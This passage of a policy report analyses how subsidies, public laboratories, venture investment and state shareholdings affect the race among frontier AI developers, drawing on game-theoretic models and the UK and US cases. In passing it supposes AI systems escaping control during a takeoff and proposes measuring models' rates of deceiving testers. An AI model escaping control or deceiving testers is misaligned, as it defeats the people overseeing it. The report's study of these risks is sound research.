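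A laboratory devoted to safety would add less to the race if it could study other people's models. The main dispute is whether it could do its work without training its own frontier models. The UK institute has shown that outsiders can discover dangerous abilities in finished models. But to learn how training produces a dangerous aim, researchers have to vary the training itself, and they don't yet know how well results from smaller models carry over to frontier models.

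As a compromise, the laboratory could be allowed to train models only as capable as those already on the market. It could then study systems roughly like the ones people use without being the first to build a more dangerous one. Its founding treaty could set this limit and require every member's consent to change it, so that no single government could remove it to win the AI race.

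## Subsidies to developers that race each other

A public laboratory might add a competitor to the race for more powerful AI, whereas subsidies usually go to companies already in it and can change how hard they compete. Economists and game theorists have built several models of such races. None is good enough to forecast the effect of a particular subsidy, but they show which facts that effect depends on.

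### Why racing makes developers less careful

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

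If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of

*s = μ / (e × n)*

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, and *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. The "enmity" *e* runs from 0, for teams that don't mind who wins, to 1, for teams that think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

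With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Extra rivals make each team less careful because a team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and a team with many rivals probably won't. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

Surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams learn each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more chances. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later found that revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, so the effect depends on the details of the race.

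Teams in this model can't buy capability, so subsidies have no role in it. Armstrong and colleagues instead suggest building trust, merging teams, and directing research towards approaches in which skimping on safety gains a team little. A government could fund the last of these through ordinary research grants.

### Cheaper computing power for everyone

An early model with public money in it comes from Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance (*Xₚ*) and safety (*Xₛ*). These produce

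*p = B × Xₚ^β*

*s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)*

where *p* is the system's performance and *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster. If *s* is 9, the odds are nine to one and the developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, while *A* and *B* measure how good the developer is at producing each.

The exponent *θ* determines how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises, so a high *θ* means a large safety tax. The exponent could be negative if customers bought only safe systems, as they might with driverless cars.

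Putting the first equation into the second gives

*s = (A / B^θ) × Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)*

If computing power gets cheaper and a developer multiplies both inputs by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of *c^(α − θβ)*. The odds improve only if *θ* is less than *α/β*.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and the developer quadruples both inputs. At a *θ* of 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster halve. At a *θ* of 0.5, they rise by about 41%:

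| *θ* | Odds multiplied by | A 10% disaster risk becomes | Safety computing needed to keep the risk at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4^0.25 ≈ 1.41 | 7.3% | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 4^0 = 1 | 10% | 4 times as much |
| 2 | 4^(−0.5) = 0.5 | 18.2% | 16 times as much |

The last column shows that a developer could keep its system safe even at a *θ* of 2 by spending far more of its computing power on safety. But a rival that put the same computing power into performance would then be more likely to win. When Jensen and colleagues calculated what identical developers would choose when competing with each other, the threshold stayed the same. The full model is too complicated to solve with algebra, so they tested many combinations of values and found a robust pattern, but they did not prove that it always holds.

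Above the threshold, a general subsidy for computing power makes a disaster more likely and a tax makes it less likely. The tax on AI chips that Jones discussed as a way to fund safety research would help in that case even before anyone spent the revenue, but it would do harm below the threshold.

Nobody knows the value of *θ*. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they get larger. This is mildly encouraging, but a chatbot's harmlessness is weak evidence about the odds of avoiding a disaster.

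A state could try to avoid the problem by subsidising only the computing power that developers use for safety. The model doesn't cover this case, because it sets the same price for computing power used for safety and for performance. A developer that had planned to buy the safety computing power anyway could spend the savings on performance.

### Backing one developer

A state could also back the developer it trusts most. In the model, a developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. If two developers are level, a developer that doubles its performance raises its chance from 50% to 67%. If it already has ten times its rival's performance, doubling raises its chance only from 91% to 95%. A developer with a huge lead therefore has little reason to spend more on performance and can spend heavily on safety.

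For this reason, Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the state wants, whatever the value of *θ*. They assume the winner's prize is fixed, but a real company can always earn more from a better product, so it might keep pushing performance even without a serious rival.

A smaller subsidy leaves the rival in the race. Suppose the state halves the price of computing power for the developer that is more afraid of a disaster. The less worried developer cuts its safety spending to catch up, and the cautious one may be unable to make up for this. In one example, one developer thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as the other does. At every value of *θ* tested, the world is safer if the state helps the *less* cautious developer. That developer gains a lead and feels less pressure, while its cautious rival is reluctant to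 cut corners to catch up. In another example, where safety is easier to produce and performance harder, helping the cautious developer is better once *θ* is high enough.

Which developer the state should help also depends on why one is more cautious. It might believe that safety is hard to achieve, while its rival thinks it is easy. When only the winner's system can cause a disaster, the state should help the worried developer if its rival is overconfident enough. If their beliefs are close, helping the overconfident developer may be better.

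Subsidizing the less productive developer in order to keep the market competitive makes sense mainly when *θ* is low, because neither developer then gives up much safety to compete. When *θ* is fairly high, a close race makes both cut corners, so it is better to help the more productive one. At still higher values, a moderate subsidy to either does harm.

Governments are likely to offer the moderate subsidies that are dangerous in this model. To put one developer so far ahead that others could not catch up, a state would have to compete with the infrastructure budgets of the large American technology companies. It would also give one company enormous power, a drawback the model does not include. But real subsidies can come with conditions, such as a commitment to safety in return for cheap computing power. Jensen and colleagues leave that case to future work, and it may be the one governments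 most need to understand.

### The prize and the shared danger

A more recent paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), quantifies the pressure to race by modeling three developers during a "takeoff period". This period starts when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means spending longer at each level with systems that might escape control.

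Two forces make the developers go too fast. One is the *hazard externality*. A catastrophe at any of the three would ruin them all, but each counts only its own third of the industry's loss. The other is competition for commercial leadership. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize, relative to that rival, by 2.5, but the industry as a whole gains nothing because someone wins the prize either way.

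Gan combines these forces in a hurdle, the smallest reduction in danger for which a developer will accept another month of delay:

*hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π*

There are *N* = 3 developers, and each loses *r* = 0.25% by waiting a month for its profits. The strength of the contest is *κ* = 0.075, and the prize's share of the industry's value is *π* = 0.5. The hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%. If a common rule set the same pace for all three, the hurdle would be only *r*, or 0.25%. A racing developer therefore refuses many delays that would benefit the whole industry.

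| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One careful developer reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If just one developer adopts the slowest pace in the table, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

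Extra safety spending also reduces the risk less than expected, because developers that feel safer race harder. In the baseline, each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety. If all three had to devote 25%, they would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only from 75.0% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

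Gan's model leaves out what customers pay developers, so developers in the model lose no revenue by using 25% of their computing power for safety and 75% for research, which leaves none for customers. Real companies need that revenue and would probably keep some computing power for customers, so a safety requirement might achieve more than the model suggests.

Developers also speed up when safety research improves. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge and developers kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. With the speed-up, it would fall only to 66%. About a quarter of the benefit is lost, but a reduction of nine percentage points would still be an excellent return on a research grant.

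These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how much developers would slow down under a common rule if they raced this hard, but it can't show that they do.

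The results also depend on the inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If that risk is below about 12%, no contest of any strength can reproduce the assumed race. The median estimates in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites are below this threshold, though the researchers were not asked about a takeoff this fast. The relative importance of the two forces is also uncertain. In the baseline, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and coordination, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%.

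Models differ on how better safety research affects a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose danger depends on how far their systems have outpaced a rising level of safety. Faster safety progress makes the firms more willing to slow down together, the opposite of the response in Gan's model, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race. Both models therefore suggest that a state can't rely on research grants alone to slow developers down.

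Voluntary safety agreements have a similar limitation. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Gan observes that the accord does not limit speed, so in the model each developer still gains just as much from going faster.

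The model's only other remedy besides a common rule is for every developer to publish its capability research immediately, so that none can get ahead and all slow to the coordinated pace. A government could require this as a condition of a subsidy. But developers could delay publishing or keep their best work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they did publish.

### Rewards and penalties

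A state can pay careful developers or punish reckless ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches in a race where teams tend to copy whoever is doing well. A team that skips safety precautions moves faster, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out all its gains.

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the race has three zones, depending on the risk of a setback. When the risk is above 78%, teams take precautions out of self-interest. When it is below 33%, the teams are better off as a group if they all skip precautions. Between those levels, everyone would gain if all teams took precautions, but teams that skip them win and the others copy them.

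In this middle zone, penalties usually work better than rewards. They can help even when punishing a reckless team slows the punisher as much as the offender. A reward helps only if it speeds up the careful team by more than it slows the giver. In the low-risk zone, strong penalties suppress fast development that would have benefited the teams, and rewards don't. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that penalties may be better when the risk is clearly high.

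This conclusion doesn't fully apply to governments. The rewards and penalties in the model come from rival teams, which slow themselves down to help or hinder others. A government would use tax money instead, which makes rewards look better. But a setback in the model hurts only the team that took the risk. If outsiders suffer most of the harm, as they would in a catastrophe, skipping precautions benefits society much less often, and the case against strong penalties is weaker.

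The model's rewards also work by making careful teams faster. In Gan's model, speed is itself dangerous, so a reward that every developer qualified for could do harm. A later summary of this research, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), cites public funding for research into beneficial AI as a real example of a positive incentive, but a grant to a university doesn't help a careful company overtake a reckless one.

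For everyday errors such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, by contrast, Tsoy finds that fines and audits make companies invest more in safety but lower their profits, and that strict enough rules could drive the model's provider out of the market. Well-aimed subsidies raise both safety and profits, at the public's expense. The state could recover some of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

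### Matching the models to real subsidies

Most public money for AI resembles one of these cases at least loosely:

| Subsidy | Closest case | What the model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Money for chip factories, or tax breaks for all data centres | Cheaper computing power for everyone (Jensen and colleagues) | Safer only if *θ* is below *α/β* |
| Cheap computing power for one national champion | A lower price for one developer (Jensen and colleagues) | Safer if the subsidy is overwhelming; a moderate one may backfire |
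| Support that brings a new company to the frontier | A fourth developer in the race (Gan) | Risk rises from 75% to 81% |
| Grants for safety methods that anyone can use | More productive safety research (Gan) | Risk falls, but a faster race cancels part of the gain |
| Payments for taking precautions | Rewards (Han and colleagues) | Useful if they are cheap for what they achieve |

The US government's investment in Intel belongs in the first row, since more chip factories should eventually make computing power cheaper for every developer. The closest parallels to the second row so far are private. Jensen and colleagues point to deals between cloud providers and single AI companies, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. Europe's free computing time for small companies hardly affects the race, because those companies are far from the frontier. A subsidy large enough to produce a European frontier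 developer would belong in the third row.

More competitors can be dangerous even if total spending stays the same. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on the size of the market. The same subsidy could therefore reduce the risk in a small market and raise it in a large one, or the reverse.

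### Data that could tell the models apart

*θ* is the easiest parameter to investigate. A public laboratory could train models with 1, 4 and 16 units of computing power and measure how much safety training each needs to bring its rate of deceiving testers down to the same level. If *α* and *β* are equal, each fourfold increase in computing power should require twice as much safety training if *θ* is 0.5, and 16 times as much if *θ* is 2. The result would be better than a guess, though it would apply only to the kind of failure tested.

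To find out whether subsidies backfire, researchers need to know how developers divide their computing power before and after they receive one. Companies publish very little about this. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper by Gan, cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share is well above the 55% in the baseline scenario, but it doesn't show how much went to safety.

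Release dates could show how developers respond to each other. If companies test their models for fewer weeks after a rival takes the lead, they are racing, and the size of the change would roughly indicate how intensely. The same records could help to decide between Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's. After a public advance in safety methods, developers should speed up if Gan's model is right and become more willing to slow down if Fudenberg and Koh's is. But important advances are rare, and many other things change at the same time.

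Experiments with people are cheaper. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. This fits the explanation that a moderate subsidy can backfire because it puts the rival behind. Researchers could test the idea directly by giving one player in each pair a subsidy, small in some pairs and overwhelming in others. Human players would be better for this than AI models, which tend to play such games more extremely, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). In that paper's version of the game, a failure harms only the company that took the risk, so a test of the hazard externality would need a rule that one player's failure ruins both.

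A government could collect the company data itself instead of waiting for outside researchers to do it. It could require any developer that accepts a subsidy to report its testing times and how it divides its computing power, starting a year before the first payment to provide a baseline.

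## Government as a venture investor

A government that acts as a venture investor buys shares in young companies alongside private investors who risk their own money. When a company is listed on a stock exchange or bought by another company (an "exit"), the state can sell its shares and reuse the money. With a subsidy, the state usually gets back only taxes, even if the company does well. A venture fund that chooses well costs taxpayers little, but it can support only companies that expect to earn money, and much safety research has no paying customers.

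### Who picks the companies and who bears the losses

A government can choose companies itself, as Singapore's EDBI and Canada's Business Development Bank have done. It can also invest in a private fund whose managers choose the companies, or promise to match whatever approved private investors put in. In Britain, the British Business Bank mostly invests through funds, while the newer Sovereign AI fund picks companies directly, according to the law firm Travers Smith. Officials who pick companies need to understand the technology and resist lobbying. Private managers may be better at both, but a government that wants them to back safety companies has to write that into their contract.

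The terms of the investment decide who gains from it. Suppose the state and a private investor each put £10 million into a start-up, and their combined shares are equally likely to end up worth £4 million, £20 million or £60 million:

| Terms | Shares worth £4 million | £20 million | £60 million | State's average profit | Private investor's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | £2 million each | £10 million each | £30 million each | £4 million | £4 million |
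| Private investor may buy the state's shares for £12 million | £2 million each | £10 million each | State £12 million, private £48 million | −£2 million | £10 million |
| Private investor gets its £10 million back first | State £0, private £4 million | £10 million each | £30 million each | £3.3 million | £4.7 million |

With the buyout option, the state loses money on average even though the start-up is a good investment, because the state gives up the large win that would have paid for the failures. In return, the private investor has a strong reason to look for companies that could do extremely well, and still loses its own money on bad ones. Protection against losses is cheaper for the state in this example, but it means the private investor loses less on a bad choice.

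Israel's Yozma programme, which began in 1993, provided up to 40% of the money for ten private funds. The funds' other investors could buy out the state's share within five years for roughly its cost plus interest. Most did, so the state gave up much of its profit to build a venture capital industry.

Britain's fund invests on the same terms as private investors, according to Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*. This protects taxpayers, but it also means that the state invests only where private investors already want to. A start-up that monitors AI agents, for example, might need £10 million, have shares that will be worth £9 million on average, and spare outsiders £30 million of harm. A private investor that put in half the money on equal terms would expect to lose £0.5 million, so it would refuse. If the state accepted worse terms, so that the private investor could expect £5.5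 million of the £9 million, the deal could go ahead. The state would lose £1.5 million on average, far less than the £30 million of harm prevented.

### Safety that someone will buy

A safety product can support a company if customers want it, if the seller can withhold it from people who don't pay, and if customers can tell whether it works. Some kinds of safety work meet these conditions much better than others:

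| Safety work | Likely buyers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | AI developers, banks, governments | Buyers can see the weaknesses that testers found, but not the ones they missed |
| Monitoring AI agents | Companies that use agents | Customers pay to protect themselves, and less to protect others |
| Evaluating models | Developers, large customers, regulators | A developer that pays for a test may prefer a lenient tester |
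| Data on AI accidents | Insurers | The data is most useful when insurers pool it, but exclusive data sells for more |
| Interpretability tools | A few frontier developers | Developers can build their own |
| Basic alignment theory | Nobody in particular | Anyone can use a published proof for free |

The Alignment Project's paper on when to give AI systems more freedom belongs in the last row. It could help every developer that sets permissions based on test results, but they can't be charged for it. A state that wants more such work has to fund it through grants or do it in its own laboratories.

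Even in the upper rows, demand depends partly on rules the investor doesn't control. A law requiring independent tests, or an insurer that refused to cover unmonitored agents, might do more for a testing or monitoring company than several million pounds of public investment.

Ownership also gives the state a financial interest in keeping safety methods exclusive. Suppose a company develops a safety test that is worth £20 million to its shareholders if sold but only £5 million if published, and publication would bring other people £60 million of benefit. A state with 10% of the shares would lose £1.5 million from publication and should accept that loss, but the private shareholders would lose £13.5 million and would probably block it. A state that wants such a test to be public would do better to fund it with a grant, or to agree on publication before investing.

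### What mixed funding does for companies

*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010) provides the broadest evidence on public venture capital. It covers 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first raised venture capital between 2000 and 2008, and counts a stock market listing or a sale to another company as a success. About 9% had received money from a government-owned or government-supported investor. Of these, 18.9% succeeded, compared with 15.3% of those with only private investors.

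The size of the public share mattered more than its presence. Brander and colleagues compared companies after allowing for country, industry, year of first investment and the experience of the investors:

| Source of venture capital | Success compared with purely private funding |
|---|---|
| Less than half from public investors | Better |
| Half or more, but not all, from public investors | Worse |
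| All from public investors | About the same |

Public investors may have picked better companies. To test for this, Brander and colleagues used differences in how much public venture money was available in each country and year, because a company that looks for investors when public money is plentiful is likely to get more of it, whatever its prospects. The pattern persisted in this test. However, the test can't rule out that governments became more active in places or years where companies were going to do better or worse anyway, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no natural experiment.

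The advantage of a minority public share appeared only when governments supported privately owned funds, for example through matching money or tax credits. Minority investments by government-owned funds had no measurable effect. Britain's new fund may therefore lack this advantage because it is government-owned, though it does invest beside private firms. Brander and colleagues suspect that government-owned funds have several aims, which makes it harder to work with investors who want only profit. A fund that cared about safety as well as returns would have the same problem.

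Companies with a majority of public money did worse only if they raised their first round when venture capital was abundant. AI companies have plenty of private money in 2026, so this result is a reason to keep public stakes small. But that abundance also makes a small public stake less likely to fund anything that private investors would not.

The evidence on whether public venture capital crowds out private investment is mixed. *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008), a study of Canada, found suggestive signs that public money displaced private money. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015), a later international study, concluded that public money mostly added to private money. Markets with more public venture capital had more funded companies and more investment per company. Canada may be unusual,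 since more than half of its companies in the international sample had public support, compared with about 5% in the United States.

The two versions of the international study also differ on why mixed funding works. In the 2010 version, the pattern remained after accounting for how much money each company had raised. In the 2015 version, Brander and colleagues attributed the better exits largely to the extra investment. If the later explanation is right, companies benefited mainly from the money and little from officials' advice or contacts.

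An exit is a poor measure of success for a safety fund. The 2010 study counted an exit as a failure if investors were known to have received less than they put in, but it had sale values for only 23% of exits. More importantly, if a frontier developer bought a monitoring company and stopped selling its product to rivals, the study's measure would count the sale as a success even though those rivals had lost a safety tool.

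### Political selection

In *Boulevard of Broken Dreams* (2009), the Harvard economist Josh Lerner examined why many public venture programmes fail. Some are too small to matter, while others are so large that they drive out private investors. Politicians spread money across regions with few promising companies, or well-connected firms capture it. Lerner recommended that governments require private investors to put in their own money, so that officials get an outside opinion on each company. His argument rests largely on case histories, and Brander and colleagues presented their own study as a step towards the more systematic research he had called for.

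Private co-investors help to limit favouritism, but they only check whether a company will make money. They have no particular reason to object if officials pass over a safety company for a defence or chip company that ministers prefer.

In-Q-Tel, which the CIA set up in 1999, reduces this problem by starting from what its customers need. It usually combines a small investment with a contract for the company to adapt its product for American intelligence agencies. In 2001 an independent panel of business executives judged the model sound but found that the CIA struggled to use the resulting products. Conflicts of interest are another weakness. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's trustees had financial ties to a company it had funded. Neither investigation compared In-Q-Tel's companies with similar ones it had turned down, so it is hard to say how much the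 fund achieved. The model could still suit AI safety, because an agency such as the UK AI Security Institute could pay a start-up to adapt a monitoring tool and then use the tool itself.

China has used public venture capital for AI on a far larger scale. By Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman's count in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), Chinese government funds invested about $184 billion in nearly 10,000 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. These funds spread their investments more widely across the country than private funds did, which could reflect the political favouritism that Lerner described. The companies they chose looked weaker beforehand than those that private funds chose, but later grew faster. Private investors tended to follow the government funds, especially when a local government had invested directly in a company that looked weak.

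One explanation is that local officials knew things about companies that distant investors did not. Another is that companies with a government shareholder found it easier to get contracts and permits. The comparison can't fully separate the two, and the second would be harder to reproduce where the state has less influence over business. The study measures growth, so it offers no evidence that public investors made Chinese AI safer.

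### Britain's Sovereign AI fund

The British government launched Sovereign AI in April 2026 with £500 million. A team of professional investors makes its investments, typically £1–10 million each, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*. Its chairman, James Wise, is a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton. His appointment brings in expertise but also calls for strict rules on any company in which Balderton has an interest.

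The fund names AI governance and safety as one of its areas of focus in Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026). By late November 2026 it had bought shares in at least seven companies:

| Company | Business | Link to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Software that lets different kinds of chips work together | None directly |
| Ineffable Intelligence | New learning algorithms | None directly |
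| Isomorphic Labs | Designing medicines | None directly |
| Augur | Spotting unusual behaviour with cameras and sensors | Protects public places, not AI systems |
| OLIX | AI chips | None directly |
| Fractile | AI chips | None directly |
| Agon | Simulated battlefields for military AI | Tests reliability, but also trains the systems |

None of the seven companies works mainly on AI safety. Agon comes closest, because its simulations can show whether a defence system still works as intended when an enemy disrupts its communications. The share of the money that has gone to safety can't be calculated because the fund, like most venture funds, doesn't disclose how much it invested in each company. A private fund at least reports to its investors, but this fund invests taxpayers' money, and taxpayers can't judge its choices without the figures.

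The secrecy also makes it hard to assess whether companies could have raised the money without the state. Fractile raised more than £500 million in November at a valuation above £5 billion, from investors including CapitalG, a fund owned by Google's parent company, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. If Sovereign AI contributed £10 million, the top of its usual range, it supplied less than 2% of the round and owns about 0.2% of the company. Fractile could almost certainly have raised that sum elsewhere. Agon's round was smaller, at $70 million, so public money may have mattered more. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* reports that a second state fund, specialising in national security, also took part.

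The Alignment Project's venture strand relies on private funders and targets commercial alignment products. Sovereign AI has much more public money and a much broader purpose.

European and Chinese programmes also aim mainly to strengthen domestic industry. The European Innovation Council combines grants with equity for young companies, and a newer scheme offers €10–30 million in equity to those working on strategic technologies, including AI. China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in early 2025.

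### Public money that makes AI more capable

A fund that backs the most promising AI companies will often speed up AI. When Sovereign AI announced its investment in Ineffable Intelligence, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it "a company at the very frontier of AI". If public money helped such a company join the race between frontier developers, it could add to the danger, as Gan's model suggests. The investments in chip companies could make computing power cheaper for everyone, which, in the model by Jensen and colleagues, may raise or lower the risk.

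Supporters can reply that £10 million is too little to affect a global race, and that Britain would have more influence over how AI develops if some leading companies were British. The first point is convincing for now because the sums are small. The second depends on whether the government uses that influence, and the conditions it has published so far are mostly about location and legality. Companies that apply for public computing time must do substantial AI research in Britain. Those that receive it, or sell shares to the fund, undergo due diligence and must obey the law, including copyright law, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. The conditions do not require companies to test models for dangerous abilities or publish safety research.

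Such conditions would be hard to add to share purchases, because a company with plenty of private offers could turn the government down. The government has more bargaining power when it gives something away. Six start-ups received free time on public supercomputers in the first round, and each recipient can get up to 1 million chip-hours, worth about £1.5 million at $2 an hour. In return, the fund obtained a right of first refusal on future investments in several of the start-ups, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*.

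That right is worth less than a warrant set at the company's earlier price. Suppose a company is worth £10 million before it uses the free computing time and £40 million afterwards. The right lets the state buy a 10% stake at the new price, for £4 million. A warrant would have let it buy the same stake for £1 million and share in the gain that its computers helped to create. The government could instead give up that gain and ask for safety work. For example, it could require a company to use 5% of its chip-hours for safety tests and let the AI Security Institute examine the resulting model.

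So far, Sovereign AI's clearest spending on safety has been as a customer. It offers up to £100 million in contracts for companies to solve problems that the government sets, and one of the first four is how organisations can adopt AI agents safely. Applicants can propose ways to assess the risk of a particular agent, or to reduce it through monitoring and controls. The scheme gives preference to solutions that many organisations can adopt, such as those built on open-source software, but suppliers keep their intellectual property.

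Such a contract gives a safety start-up revenue and a well-known first customer, which may help it raise private money without the state taking a stake. The autumn 2026 Budget provided another £80 million for these contracts, and £60 million for the fund to invest in physical and industrial AI, such as robotics, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). To get more safety products from the same money, the government could reserve some of the new contracts for testing and monitoring tools that its departments need.

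## Public stakes in AI companies

In 2026 American politicians and AI executives were discussing public ownership of companies that were already enormous, rather than start-ups, with proposals ranging from 5% to 50% of each leading developer. The percentage alone does not determine what the public would get, because a share carries several separate rights and a state can hold some of them without the others.

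### The rights in a share

| Right | What it gives the state | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends | Part of any profit the company pays out | Directors decide whether to pay, and a company that is losing money usually doesn't |
| Sale value | Cash when the state sells | A large sale can push the price down |
| Votes | A say in electing directors, in mergers and in a few other decisions | Shareholders don't vote on product releases or research budgets |
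| Board seats | A person present when directors decide | Directors normally have to serve the company, not whoever chose them |
| Information | Plans, accounts or test results that the public doesn't see | Ordinary shareholders of a listed company see only what it publishes |
| Vetoes | The power to block listed decisions | A veto can't make the company start anything |

A state's voting power depends on who holds the other votes. A founder with 51% of the votes can outvote a state whether it holds 5% or 49%. In a company without large owners, where holders of perhaps 60% of the shares vote, a state with 5% casts about one vote in twelve and might decide a close election.

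A state can get some of these rights without owning shares, which it needs only for a claim on the company's value. The UK AI Security Institute tests developers' models under voluntary agreements, and a government could write a right to see test results into a grant or supply contract.

### How a state acquires a stake

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and issues new shares so that the state ends up with 5%. If the state buys them at a fair price, it pays about $5.3 billion. The company is then worth $105.3 billion, and the other shareholders still have $100 billion. If the state gets the shares for nothing, the others are left with $95 billion. This loss is the same whether the shares are a gift, which the company agrees to, or a tax, which it doesn't.

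| Route | What the state gives | Who bears the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Cash | Taxpayers, if the shares lose value | Canada and Cohere |
| Conversion of a grant | Money it had already promised | Existing shareholders | Intel |
| Donation | Nothing officially, perhaps goodwill | Existing shareholders | OpenAI's reported offer |
| Tax paid in shares | Nothing | Existing shareholders | Senator Sanders's bill |
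| Warrant | A loan or other support | Existing shareholders, if the company does well | Chrysler |
| Swap for public compute | Time on public computers | Taxpayers at first, then shareholders | Sarvam, reportedly |
| Condition of an approval | Permission for a deal | The company, which loses some freedom | U.S. Steel |

The compute swap is the newest of these. Kalash describes reports that India might take a small stake in Sarvam AI, one of its leading AI companies, after supporting it through the national AI programme. In a swap, the two sides have to agree on the value of both the company and the computing time. If a start-up worth $500 million receives computing time worth $25 million, a fair exchange gives the state about 4.8%. If the government valued the start-up at $250 million, it would ask for 9.1%.

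### Stakes the United States already holds

By summer 2026 the US government had announced about 30 stakes worth $26.7 billion, Patterson and Mallaby say in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Four agencies arranged the deals, and no single law covers them all.

The largest of these stakes is in Intel. In August 2025 the US government bought 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion, according to Financial Express' *Trump asked Intel for 10% of the company*. The money came from unspent funds under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and from a programme for secure military chips. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it has little say in how the company is run despite the size of its stake.

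The investment has done very well on paper. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026. Trump put the government's gain at $60–70 billion, which looks too high. A fivefold rise from the price the government paid would make its shares worth about $44 billion, a gain of $35 billion. If the rise is instead measured from Intel's market price at the time of the purchase, which was closer to $25, the gain would be about $45 billion.

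It is hard to know how much of this gain the investment created. Chip shares in general also rose, though by much less. Mallaby also cites a New York Times report that the commerce secretary called the heads of other technology companies and urged them to use Intel's chips. If those calls raised Intel's share price, some of the public's profit came at the expense of companies that would have preferred another supplier. The stake has done less for employment, one of the CHIPS Act's original aims, because Intel has cut about 15% of its workforce.

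Converting grants into shares also makes future grants less effective, which the share price doesn't reflect. The next company promised a grant has to consider that the government may later ask for shares, so a grant of the same size will persuade it to build less.

The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the government the opposite mix of rights, with vetoes but no claim on profits. The government can block the company from moving jobs, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh, changing its name, or cutting the roughly $11 billion investment that its Japanese buyer promised by 2028. The president can also appoint one director.

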